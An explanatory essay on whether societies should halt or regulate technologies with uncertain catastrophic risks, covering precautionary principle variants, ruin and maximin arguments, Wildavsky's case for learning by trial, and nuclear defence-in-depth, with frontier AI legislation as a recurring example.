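# Moratorium or Regulated Continuation: How Societies Respond to Uncertain Catastrophic Hazards from New Technologies

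## The choice between halting a technology and regulating it

A moratorium is a halt that its supporters intend to be temporary. Governments, and sometimes scientists, have turned to moratoria when a new technology might cause a catastrophe and nobody knew how likely that was. The main alternative is regulated continuation, in which the activity goes on under accident-prevention rules, usually with a way to pay for the harm that still occurs. Societies have faced this choice over nuclear power, synthetic chemicals and genetic engineering, and legislators faced it again in 2026 with bills to ban or pause the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day.

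Waiting for proof of harm has a poor record. Regulators long disregarded the danger of asbestos because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease, and proof in such cases often came too late to prevent severe damage (*Precautionary Principles*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) adds the examples of tobacco and mad cow disease, drawing on a European Environment Agency study of ignored warnings. These cases show that uncertainty is a bad excuse for doing nothing, but they are weaker evidence for halting a technology because they leave out the warnings that didn't come true.

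### Hazard, risk and uncertainty

Regulators distinguish between hazard and risk, words that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A hazard is anything that can do harm, and a risk is the likelihood that it will. *Hazard vs. Risk*, a short guide from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), gives the example that a shark in the sea is a hazard, and swimming with it is a risk.

Economists often use "risk" more narrowly, following Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). For Knight, people face risk when they know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation or from past statistics. A fire insurer, for example, cannot tell which of the ten thousand houses it covers will burn next year, but it knows from its records roughly how many will.

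Knight reserved the word "uncertainty" for situations so unusual that there are no similar cases to count. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying, and somebody proposes adding iron acetate to it. Scientists disagree about whether the compound will save the lake, the lake will recover without help, or it will die whatever anyone does. The compound would also harm the land animals that drink there. People can list the possible outcomes but can't attach a well-founded probability to any of them.

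Most new technologies with catastrophic potential resemble the lake. Some are worse because nobody can list all the possible outcomes, a condition decision theorists call ignorance. Many real cases fall in between, where experts have a vague sense that one outcome is more likely than another but cannot give a precise probability.

An insurer deals with risk by pooling it, so that homeowners whose houses do not burn pay for the losses of those whose houses do. Knight thought that people do something similar with their own decisions, since few treat a choice as isolated when they expect to face others like it. He made an exception for decisions on which a person's whole fortune or life depends. A society deciding about a technology that could destroy it is in the same position, because gains from its other decisions could not make up for the loss.

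### The scale of responses

Responses to a potentially dangerous technology range from doing nothing to banning it permanently. They differ mainly in what the law allows before anyone has proved the technology safe or dangerous, and in who must produce evidence to change that.

| Response | Allowed by default | Who must prove what | When the rule takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Nothing in the class | No showing of safety reopens the activity; opponents of the ban must get the law changed | Before harm |
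| Moratorium with exit conditions | Nothing until the conditions hold | Those who want to resume must show that the stated conditions hold | Before harm |
| Moratorium without exit conditions | Nothing until a set date or a new decision | There is no stated test; the outcome depends on a later political decision | Before harm |
| Licensing case by case | Nothing without a licence | Each applicant must show that its plant, product or model meets the standard | Before harm, one case at a time |
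| General safety rules | Everything that complies | The regulator must justify the rule and show any breach | Before harm, with penalties for breaches |
| Liability and compensation | Everything | The victim must show harm and its cause, and also carelessness unless liability is strict | After harm |
| No special rule | Everything | Whoever wants a restriction must make the case for one; victims have only the ordinary law | After harm, if at all |

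How a moratorium ends depends on its terms. If it has exit conditions, researchers know what evidence would end it, though the conditions may prove very hard to meet. If it has only an end date, it lapses unless its supporters win a renewal. If it has neither, it stays in force until its opponents can assemble a majority against it, which makes it hard to distinguish from a ban.

The default rule matters most when a regulator does not act. Sachs notes that before 1962, American law treated an application for a new drug as approved unless the government issued an order against it. After that, the manufacturer needed explicit approval. If no official reviewed an application, the drug could be sold under the old rule but not under the new one.

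Further down the scale, someone other than the producer has to supply the evidence. Sachs's main example is the American chemicals statute of 1976 as it stood when he wrote in 2011. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to prove "unreasonable risk" to restrict a chemical, but the statute did not require the routine risk assessments that would have given the agency the data. In the European Union, too, consumers and their associations must demonstrate the danger in most cases, according to *The precautionary principle*, a summary on EUR-Lex, the Union's official law site. The exceptions are medicines, pesticides and food additives.

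Liability lets a producer proceed but can require it to pay afterward for harm it causes. Although the law intervenes only after harm, the prospect of paying may make a firm careful in advance. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless, so the victim does not have to prove carelessness. The victim must still prove that the firm caused the harm, which is often the hardest part when a disease appears decades after the exposure. Even Sachs, who wants more control in advance, accepts that lawsuits suit discrete risks that affect relatively few people.

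Legislators can also combine these responses, for instance by attaching safety rules and a source of compensation to a licence. In 1976 Congress made it illegal to run a hazardous-waste facility without a permit, partly to ensure that operators were qualified, took proper precautions and carried adequate insurance.

### Why licensing lies close to a moratorium

Licensing starts from a prohibition, though it sounds like the moderate option. In American law, as Ruhl and Biber describe in *The Permit Power Revisited* (2014), the legislature forbids an activity by statute and then gives an agency discretion to authorize it on terms the agency sets. The legal scholar Richard Epstein had attacked this arrangement two decades earlier, and Ruhl and Biber agree with him at least that the power is enormous.

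In the United States, no one may sell a new pesticide until the EPA has registered it, so each new product starts out, in effect, under a moratorium. The manufacturer must compile the data, which can require more than 100 scientific studies and tests, and persuade the agency that the product will work without unreasonable harm to the environment. The agency then reviews the data and, if the product passes, approves the label and any limits on use.

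A licensing authority tests each product separately, so a firm with good data can sell its pesticide while a competitor with bad data cannot. A moratorium on new pesticides would stop both firms until someone settled the safety question for the whole class, and the firm with good data could not lift it alone.

Licensing, unlike a moratorium, therefore requires a test that somebody knows how to write. Drug regulators can ask for trials because a dangerous drug usually harms some of the people who take it, and researchers can count them. It is much less clear what an applicant should submit when the feared event is a single catastrophe that has never happened. If the regulator cannot say what evidence would be enough, or sets a standard that no applicant can meet, the licensing system is in effect a moratorium. Licensing can also be too lax. Sachs concedes that an underfunded review may give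 only the appearance of control, citing the poor oversight before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

Licensing also overlaps with general rules. Biber and Ruhl (2016), in a later article also called *The Permit Power Revisited*, contrast specific permits, which follow a detailed inquiry into one applicant, with general permits, which an agency issues for a broad category of activity before anyone applies. An operator under a general permit is in much the same position as a firm under ordinary safety rules. A review of their work in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, places permits on a spectrum from general exceptions to general prohibitions.

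### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require protective action before anyone has proved a hazard scientifically. Only some versions require a halt, although people often cite the principle as if it always did.

The usual example of the weak form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which 172 countries adopted by consensus. Under it, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage". The strong form usually means the Wingspread Statement, which 32 scientists, lawyers, officials and activists agreed on at a US conference convened by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN). The statement, published in SEHN's *Wingspread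 Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), holds that precautionary measures "should be taken" when an activity raises threats of harm, and that the activity's proponent, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof".

Suppose a firm wants to sell a new solvent, and two animal studies hint at birth defects while a third finds nothing. Under Principle 15, a government could restrict the solvent now, and the firm could not defeat the restriction merely by pointing out that the science is unsettled. But the government could also do nothing if it decided that every available measure cost too much for the protection it provided. Principle 15 rules out scientific uncertainty alone as a reason for delay, but it does not require a moratorium or determine who has to do the next study.

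The Wingspread Statement calls for some precautionary measure and requires the firm to justify its solvent. The measure need not be a prohibition. Sachs lists restrictions on use and warning requirements among the options, and the statement calls for an examination of all alternatives, "including no action". The statement sets no threshold of seriousness, so read literally it covers even trivial dangers, and it does not specify how much proof is enough. Sachs limits his own version to serious threats but leaves the standard of proof to legislatures, which might require a firm to show that its product poses no substantial risk to health, or that the benefits outweigh the risks.

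The burden of proof thus involves at least two questions, who must prove something and to what standard, and the standard can matter more. Some campaigners have demanded a standard that most technologies could never meet. Sachs quotes the president of Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, testifying to the US Senate in 2002 that an activity that risks significant damage must wait until science shows that the damage will not occur. A halt on those terms would in effect be permanent for most technologies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that demanding certainty misunderstands what it means to reverse the burden, which is that proponents must prove safety up to some threshold, where previously opponents had to prove harm up to some threshold.

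Moving the burden of proof also changes what people find out, because a firm that must show its product is safe has to pay for the studies. If the product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, the firm has a reason not to look too hard for hazards. This seems to me the best argument for the strong form, and it holds even for people who dislike prohibitions.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the sharpest criticism of the strong form in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He calls it "literally paralyzing" because, in the cases that matter, every course, including inaction, creates some risk, so a rule against creating risks forbids them all. Sachs replies that Sunstein has chosen an extreme definition, and that the United States has run drug approval on strong precautionary lines for decades while building a very innovative pharmaceutical industry. This reply works for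 licensing but much less well for a moratorium, since a drug company with a good product can get through an approval process but not through a halt on the whole class. Sunstein's criticism therefore still applies to moratoriums, and anyone who proposes one has to count the harm that the halted technology would have prevented.

European officials have mostly taken a middle position. In announcing its guidelines on the precautionary principle, the European Commission (2000) asked for proportionate measures that take account of the costs and benefits of both action and inaction. It said authorities should keep the measures while the data remain incomplete and the risk too high to impose on society, and review them as new data arrive. Authorities may also assign responsibility for producing the evidence. Either a moratorium with exit conditions or a licensing scheme could meet these criteria.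 According to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2015), most experts agree that the principle does not in itself call for bans or a reversed burden of proof.

### The three positions and what divides them

The principle does not determine which response is right, so the debate has to be about the particular technology. Supporters of a moratorium would stop the whole class of activity until people understand it better. Supporters of safety rules would let it continue under standards, inspections and often licences, and accept the remaining risk. Supporters of liability and compensation would leave most decisions about precautions to the people who run the activity, and make them pay for any damage it causes.

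The choice between a halt and regulation depends largely on whether a society could survive a mistake. Safety rules usually improve after accidents, which is tolerable if the accident destroys a factory, but no rules can improve after an accident that kills everyone who might have learned from it. This is the starting point of arguments for a halt that are based only on the worst outcome or on the chance of ruin.

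A halt must also have some benefit, usually knowledge. Stewart (2002), in *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty*, rejects strong precaution and denies that uncertainty alone justifies it, but he still wants regulators to count the value of getting more information before a risky activity goes ahead. A critic of the precautionary principle can therefore support a pause that would produce useful information. But some facts about a technology can be learned only by working on it, and a broad enough halt stops that work too.

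Compensation can replace a burnt house or support an injured worker, but it can do little for the dead. A firm that has caused a large enough disaster will also not have the money to pay it.

If laboratories in another country carry on during a halt, or work continues in secret, the hazard remains and the people who complied have only lost their influence over it. A halt that holds may last longer than the reasons for it, because officials would be blamed for an accident after lifting it but would receive little blame for the benefits lost by keeping it in place.

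When there is little evidence, the burden of proof can decide whether a technology is halted or regulated before anyone examines it. Developers will usually fail if they must show that a catastrophe will not happen, as will their opponents if they must show that it will.

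## The case for a moratorium

In their best arguments, supporters of a moratorium claim that a society should refuse to take even a small chance of a loss from which nobody could recover. They therefore do not need to show that a catastrophe is likely. Some of these arguments rely on probability theory and others on moral duty, so an objection that defeats one may not apply to another.

### Ruin

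*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) takes the idea of ruin from gambling and insurance. A gambler with some money left can win back his losses, but once he has lost everything he can no longer bet. Mathematically, ruin is an absorbing barrier, a point at which a process ends regardless of its prospects, and for humanity it would mean extinction.

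Small risks of ruin add up if people keep taking them. If each trial of a technology carries an independent 1% chance of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* trials is 0.99 to the power of *n*. The chance of ruin is therefore about 63% over 100 trials and more than 99% over 500. Taleb and colleagues give the example of a one in ten thousand chance per trial, which also leads to about a 63% chance of ruin after 10,000 trials.

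"The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)" (2014) argues that even a small risk of ruin becomes a near certainty if people take it enough times. The paper predicts that they will keep taking such risks, because anyone who finds one of them reasonable has the same grounds for accepting the next. It concludes that policymakers should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable.

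This conclusion follows only if the danger per trial does not shrink quickly. If lessons from each trial halved the danger of the next, starting from 1%, the total chance of ruin would stay below 2% however many trials were run. A supporter of safety rules can accept the mathematics and still argue that good rules would make the danger fall fast enough. That argument is least convincing when ordinary trials teach people little about the worst outcome, or when each new version of the technology is more powerful than the last.

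Cost-benefit analysis multiplies each gain and loss by its probability and compares the totals. Taleb and colleagues also reject this method for permanent losses. They measure harm by adding up the destruction over all the time it lasts, so harm that lasts forever is infinite. Multiplying it by any probability above zero still gives infinity, which no finite benefit can offset, however likely.

Treating the harm of extinction as infinite has two problems, though. Humanity will presumably die out someday anyway, so an early extinction would destroy a vast but finite future. Probability then matters again, and a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction might be worth taking for a large enough benefit. If the loss were infinite, halting the technology would also have infinite expected harm, because there is some tiny chance that the technology would have saved humanity from an asteroid or a plague.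 The calculation could not then rank the two choices.

The philosopher Neil Manson had made a more general version of this objection in 2002, and Turner and Hartzell start from it in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004). Under what Manson called the catastrophe principle, the bare possibility of a catastrophe is enough to require precautions. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. Critics of Pascal answer that God might instead punish people who believe in order to avoid suffering, so the bare possibility of punishment is also a reason not to believe. In the same way, nobody can rule out that the precautions themselves will lead to catastrophe.

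Supporters of a moratorium need some evidence that the catastrophe could happen, but it is hard to say how much. Turner and Hartzell point out that if the threshold is too low, people can invoke the precautionary principle against anything, and if it is too high, the principle no longer applies when the science is uncertain, which is the situation it was meant for. One answer, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the ethicist David Resnik, is to require scientific reasons for taking a threat seriously, such as a precedent or a close analogy, but not an estimate of its probability.

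Taleb and colleagues are more convincing about evidence. A society can't learn from its own ruin, and a clean safety record proves little when the feared event is rare. If each trial carried a 1% risk of ruin, a society would still get through 100 trials unharmed more than a third of the time, and its officials might well conclude that the technology was safe. Doubts about scientific models should also make people more careful, because an unreliable model may be wrong about the worst outcomes too.

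### Which technologies could cause ruin

Taleb and colleagues would apply this reasoning to only a few technologies. They ask whether the harm could spread through a whole system, and whether a single event could outweigh all the others combined. Statisticians call harms of the second kind fat-tailed. Wealth is also fat-tailed, because one person can own more than the poorest two billion people combined. Human weight is thin-tailed, since nobody weighs as much as ten average adults.

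This is their answer to the objection that a cautious person could never cross the road. One pedestrian's death does not cause others, and road deaths do not suddenly multiply until they threaten the species. They similarly reject the claim that precaution would require people to act as if the Loch Ness monster existed, because a monster could harm only people who went near the lake.

Taleb and colleagues treat nuclear power and genetically modified crops differently. They accept cost-benefit analysis for small-scale nuclear power because experts have studied nuclear accidents extensively and the damage from a single plant would be far from global. They would reconsider if nuclear power grew so much that the harm was no longer local. They want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can breed with wild plants, after which nobody can separate the two. Almost 90% of American corn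 and 94% of American soybeans were genetically modified in 2014, so a mistake could reach much of the food supply before anyone noticed it.

The case against genetically modified crops is weaker than it looks. Taleb and colleagues give good reasons to think that a modified gene could spread, but they do not explain how that spread would cause the world's food supply to collapse. They think they don't need to, because analysts can determine whether a harm could spread without knowing what the harm would be. But many things spread without causing ruin, so the argument also has to show that the spread of a modified gene could be ruinous.

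It is also hard to see how a halt on these terms would end. Taleb and colleagues would require those who want to proceed to show with near-certainty that the technology is safe. But they also hold that experiments cannot reveal every effect on a complex system, and that the absence of harm is weak evidence until a change to such a system has a very long history. A halt prevents that history from building up. Their most practical suggestion is barriers that keep failures local, so that people can experiment without exposing everyone. A moratorium that allowed contained trials could at least produce the evidence for ending it.

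### Choosing the least bad worst case

Another argument for a halt comes from decision theory and does not depend on infinite losses. Under the maximin rule, a person chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a limited version of this rule in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). Sunstein (2024) quotes one of Gardiner's examples in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, in which option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds would be wise to take B.

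Maximin is far too cautious to use as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one option that yields either 7 or 6 and another that yields either 15 or 5. Maximin favors the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Following the rule would be unreasonable if the worse scenario had only a 1% chance of occurring.

Gardiner therefore limits maximin to decisions that meet four conditions, most of which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls:

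- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people deciding care little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they would reject have unacceptable worst outcomes.
- The outcomes they consider are realistic.

Genetically modified crops are a useful test because they come closest to meeting the condition about probabilities. Turner and Hartzell cite fears that modified corn might harm monarch butterflies and that modified salmon might escape from fish farms. They note that researchers have struggled to estimate how likely such harms are and how bad they would be.

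A collapse of the food supply would clearly be unacceptable, but the minimum that a halt guarantees must also be acceptable, and for some people it may not be. Plant scientists developed golden rice, which contains a precursor of vitamin A, to help poor populations who lack the vitamin. A halt protects well-fed consumers and takes almost nothing from them, but it may leave a malnourished child with a deficiency the rice could have treated.

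The same example casts doubt on Gardiner's condition that there is little to gain. Taleb and colleagues answer that traditional vitamin fortification could serve the same purpose, and that hunger comes from bad policy. By their figures, the United States burned over 40% of its corn crop as ethanol, enough to feed two thirds of a billion people. If governments adopted these alternatives, modified crops would add little and Gardiner's condition would hold. Until they do, the people who would benefit from the crops stand to lose a good deal from a halt.

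The spread of genes to wild plants is a realistic threat, but the collapse of the food supply remains a conjecture. Gardiner's conditions therefore do not support a halt on all genetically modified crops. They might support a halt on a variety that crosses easily with wild plants and offers only a slightly better yield.

The condition about gains will be an obstacle for most powerful technologies, because people develop them in the expectation of large benefits. Sunstein warns against using maximin where it would eliminate such benefits, including possible "miracles". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Jonathan Aldred has proposed interpreting the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. This makes maximin applicable to technologies with large benefits, but it assumes much of what the argument for a halt was supposed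 to prove.

### Other rules for deciding without probabilities

Some critics think that maximin adds nothing to ordinary methods. The philosopher Greg Bognar argues that wherever Gardiner's conditions hold, a person could reach the same decision by treating all outcomes as equally likely and maximizing the expected benefit. In Gardiner's example, an even chance of a bullet is plainly not worth an extra $50. Sunstein objects that, without evidence, equal probabilities are as arbitrary as any others. Bognar's argument does little to weaken the case for a halt, however, because a decision is easier to defend when two methods support it.

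Minimax regret, a different rule, is a greater threat to the case for a moratorium. Someone who follows it works out how much worse each option could turn out than the best choice in hindsight, and picks the option for which this maximum regret is smallest. Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake shows how the two rules can disagree. He assigns −12 to the death of the lake and −5 to the harm that iron acetate would do to animals drinking there.

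| Choice | Only iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Maximin favors doing nothing, since its worst outcome (−12) is better than the worst outcome of adding the iron (−17). Minimax regret favors adding the iron, because doing nothing might let the lake die when the iron could have saved it. Hansson prefers maximin because he takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst outcome. Those who prefer minimax regret want a rule that gives some weight to missed benefits, and halting a technology may mean missing many. The absence of probabilities is therefore not enough to justify a halt.

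*There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further, doubting that any single rule captures what people mean by precaution. It suggests that a handful of practices from navigation do so better than Gardiner's principle. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) instead defends focusing on worst cases as a way of avoiding risk, and finds this a better basis than dislike of unknown probabilities. On that view, the case for a halt could still hold even with a reliable estimate of the danger.

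### The duty not to gamble with humanity

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (English edition 1984), the philosopher Hans Jonas argues that caution is a moral duty. According to *A Reading of the conception of man in Hans Jonas' works* (2004), his basic imperative is to act so that the effects are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life. He concludes that people must never stake "the existence or essence of man as a whole" on an action's outcome. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, presents this as a challenge to the belief that technology must improve the human condition at all costs.

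People may gamble with their own savings, but a trustee may not bet a child's entire inheritance, even at good odds, because the child has not agreed to the bet and would have nothing left if it failed. Future generations are in the child's position. Jonas's duty protects the essence of humanity as well as its existence, so it also covers futures in which people survive but no longer live genuinely human lives. This makes the duty broader than a rule against extinction and harder to apply, because people disagree about which lives are genuinely human.

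Jonas also wants people to give more heed to "the prophecy of doom" than to "the prophecy of bliss". Turner and Hartzell object that he does not say how much more. Other critics argue that systematically giving extra weight to bad news distorts people's beliefs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of precaution answer that scientists are looking for the truth, while regulators are trying to reduce harm and can act on a warning that scientists would not yet accept as established.

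### Dangers on both sides

These arguments are easiest to accept if a halt is safe. Sunstein denied that it is when he called strong precaution paralyzing. He thought people overlook the dangers of a halt because they feel losses more keenly than missed gains and tend to assume nature is benign.

Limiting the precautionary principle to catastrophic harms answers Sunstein's objection better than limiting it to plausible threats, as defenders often propose. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his objection assumes that any risk at all triggers precaution and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are roughly equal. If only catastrophic harm triggers the principle, and only the technology could cause such harm, the principle forbids the technology and allows the halt. Requiring plausibility does not have this effect, because many of the dangers of halting a technology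 are plausible, and Sunstein had already included a minimal threshold of plausibility in the strong version he attacked.

This reply makes the principle coherent, but a society that follows the principle might have to accept a large and fairly certain loss to avoid a remote catastrophe. The reply also fails where the halted technology might have prevented a different catastrophe, because both choices then have an unacceptable worst outcome.

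Taleb and colleagues argue that stopping an activity returns the world to conditions that life has survived through trillions of natural variations over three billion years, while going ahead adds something untested. This makes sense for a technology that nobody uses yet, but once farms or hospitals depend on it, stopping also has untested effects. Life's long survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because only people on a planet where life survived could observe it.

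Sunstein himself came to support a limited form of precaution. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) defends precautions against the worst case when catastrophic outcomes are possible. He argues that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected loss from a catastrophe, and that politicians put off precautions that impose immediate burdens for much later benefits. He also relies on the distinction between risk and uncertainty, since nobody can calculate an expected loss without probabilities.

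By 2024 Sunstein was stressing the limits of this approach. If regulators know the range of possible costs and benefits, they may not need maximin. He imagines a technology that would cost society $500 million and bring benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion. Nobody knows where in that range the benefits would fall, but even the lowest figure exceeds the cost, so a ban would be a mistake. Comparing the ranges doesn't settle the matter when the harm might run from zero to human extinction and the benefits from zero to trillions of dollars, and Sunstein offers no general rule for that case. He notes that new information sometimes turns uncertainty into measurable risk, which may favor delay, although delay has drawbacks too.

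### Strict action or a halt

Someone who accepts that a catastrophe justifies strict precautions must still decide which precautions to take. Turner and Hartzell distinguish between abstaining from a dangerous activity, making the harm less likely, reducing its extent and repairing the damage afterward. Only abstaining halts the activity. Two of the versions of the precautionary principle that Richard Stewart distinguished also differ in the precaution they require. Both apply to any activity with an uncertain potential for substantial harm, unless the activity's supporters can show that it poses no appreciable risk. One version prohibits the activity, while the other requires it to use the best available safety technology.

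Under a strict reading, maximin seems to favor the prohibition, but only if a halt would remove the danger. Suppose that safety rules would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 0.1%. Most people would call this an enormous improvement, but extinction would still be possible, so the worst outcome would be the same as with no rules. If a rival country or a secret laboratory might still cause the catastrophe during a halt, the worst outcome would be the same under all three options. Officials would then have to ask which option made extinction least likely, and they could not use maximin to decide this because it ignores probabilities.

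*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson 2024), published on the legal site Lawfare, argues for regulating AI using maximin, the principle of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Tokson criticizes commentators who would ignore catastrophic dangers from AI because nobody can measure them precisely. He reports that a majority of AI experts in a recent survey put the chance of human extinction or an equivalent outcome at 10% or more. He concludes that "meaningful regulation" is better than leaving developers alone or waiting for better evidence, and supports SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of frontier AI models.

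Tokson does not consider a ban or a moratorium. He argues that regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe. That is a good reason to regulate, but it depends on making catastrophe less likely, and strict maximin ignores likelihood. He also believes that experts can estimate the chance of extinction by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to it. The more reliable such estimates are, the less reason there is to use maximin. A supporter of a moratorium could accept his premises and argue that the worst outcome would still be possible under SB 1047. To justify a halt by maximin, that supporter would have to show that a halt would make the catastrophe impossible and that people could accept what they would give up.

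## The case for continuing under safety rules

Supporters of continuing under safety rules think people learn what is dangerous about a technology mostly by using it, so a society that stops using it also stops learning how to make it safe. For this reason, they don't consider a halt the cautious choice. The fullest version of this argument is in *Searching for Safety* (1988), by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky.

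### Learning from error

Wildavsky had sketched the argument in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter he wrote four days after a reactor overheated and released radioactive gas at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He accused opponents of nuclear power of replacing trial and error with "trial without error", a rule against trying anything new without a guarantee against mistakes. The steam engine would have failed that test. First models are rarely reliable, he wrote, and engineers remove the faults with experience. With fewer trials, engineers have fewer mistakes to learn from, and more of the faults remain.

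Aaron Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which means preventing harm in advance, from resilience, the ability to recover from harm and learn from it. *Risk and Safety* (Wildavsky and Wildavsky) argues that anticipation works only if people know what the harm will be, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience requires general resources, such as wealth and knowledge, that people can use against dangers nobody foresaw. For example, a town with savings and good engineers can respond to a flood or a fire, but if it spends its whole budget on a flood wall, it has nothing left to fight a fire.

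On this view, uncertainty is a reason not to rely on prediction. In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a 1990 review, the sociologist James Short reports that Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it.

But Wildavsky made an exception for catastrophes. In his letter, he conceded that leaving everything to resilience would overload a society's ability to respond, and he favored guarding in advance against the most likely or most dangerous harms. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) had also argued that people need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover" when the slightest error could spread through a whole system. Taleb and colleagues say much the same about ruin, and disagree with Wildavsky mainly about how many technologies are that dangerous.

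Wildavsky reasoned that because society keeps getting safer while new hazards keep appearing, the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short objects that many "new" hazards are old ones scientists have only recently discovered, and that health improved partly because governments monitored it, which is a form of anticipation. He also criticizes Wildavsky for adding up benefits and harms across society while paying little attention to who bears them. Taleb and colleagues' warning about clean safety records also applies here.

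Wildavsky's argument is also awkward for supporters of safety rules, because most rules are a form of anticipation. AEI (2024), a Washington think tank, used his book to argue against SB 1047, the California AI bill, objecting that the bill depended on a government committee being able to choose the right safety measures. Anyone who uses Wildavsky to defend regulated continuation therefore has to show that regulators can revise the rules as they learn from experience.

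### Comparing total risks

A restriction can also cause harm. In *Risk vs. Risk*, Graham and Wiener (1995) collected cases in which efforts to reduce one danger created another. They call the danger a regulator sets out to reduce the target risk, and any danger the measure adds a countervailing risk. Esty (1996), in *What's the Risk in Risk?*, describes Graham and Wiener's four kinds of trade-off. The asbestos example below comes from Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, and the others come from Esty.

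| Trade-off | Type of harm | People harmed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | Same | Same | Fuel-efficient cars cost less to run, so people drive more and lose part of the saving |
| Substitution | Different | Same | Less chlorine in drinking water lowers the risk of cancer but allows more waterborne disease |
| Transfer | Same | Different | A campaign against an incinerator moves it to a community with less influence |
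| Transformation | Different | Different | Removing asbestos protects a building's occupants from cancer but exposes workers to injury |

Wiener cites American government figures from 1997 showing that driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 people and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 people and killed 32 children. A ban would have caused far more deaths than it prevented. Weaker airbags would kill fewer children but also save fewer adults. Wiener hoped for a "smart" airbag that would kill fewer children and save more adults, and engineers knew to look for one because crashes had shown whom the existing airbags were killing.

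He does not offer this as an argument against regulation, which he thinks has almost certainly helped more than it has hurt. He also warns that people exaggerate some of the trade-offs.

The same reasoning applies to a moratorium. A halt on nuclear power doesn't reduce the demand for electricity, and if coal plants meet that demand, people breathe dirtier air. But officials need estimates of both dangers to compare them. Researchers can estimate deaths from air pollution, but nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe with similar confidence. Officials may then give more weight to the danger that is easier to measure. Graham and Wiener's cases show that a halt causes harm, but they don't show that the harm outweighs the benefit.

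### How the nuclear industry prevents accidents

Engineers have worked out accident prevention in unusual detail for nuclear power. They begin with a list of design-basis accidents, each representing a group of similar ones, and must demonstrate that the plant's safety systems can cope with every accident on the list. A typical example is a break in a pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor, according to *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

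Because no list can include everything, engineers add further protection, an approach called defence in depth. In a water-cooled reactor, four physical barriers usually separate the radioactive material from the public: the solid fuel itself, the metal tubes around it, the walls of the cooling system and the containment building. Five levels of defence protect those barriers and the people outside:

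1. Careful design, construction and training prevent faults.
2. Instruments and automatic controls catch a fault before it becomes an accident.
3. Safety systems, such as emergency cooling, control design-basis accidents.
4. Staff limit the damage from accidents worse than the designers planned for.
5. Authorities shelter or evacuate people if radioactive material escapes.

The IAEA group stresses that the levels of defence should be independent, so that a failure at one does not disable the next. It also says that having several levels does not justify running a plant while one is missing.

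Analysts use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often the defences would fail. As the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* explains, they choose an outcome to prevent, list the events that could start it and work out which further failures would have to follow. They multiply the chances along each sequence, then add the results for all the sequences that lead to the same outcome.

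Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation. The plant has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool the reactor core, and each pump fails to start one time in 100. If the two pumps fail independently, the yearly chance of damage to the core is

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000.

If the containment building then fails in one such accident out of ten, the yearly chance of a large release is one in 100 million. Engineers could not confirm that figure by waiting for accidents, but they could check with a few hundred tests whether a pump fails one time in 100. The IAEA group makes the same argument for independent defences, which allow each part to have a failure rate that people can observe. This partly answers the worry that a clean record proves little about rare disasters.

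The multiplication is wrong if one cause can disable both pumps. Suppose they stand in the same basement, and once in 1,000 years a flood cuts off the cooling and disables both pumps. Floods alone then give a yearly chance of core damage of one in 1,000, which is 10,000 times the earlier figure. A third pump in the same basement would make no difference. Less dramatic causes can also raise the risk: if one pump failure in 20 comes from something that disables both pumps, such as a repeated maintenance error, the chance that both fail rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 1,700.

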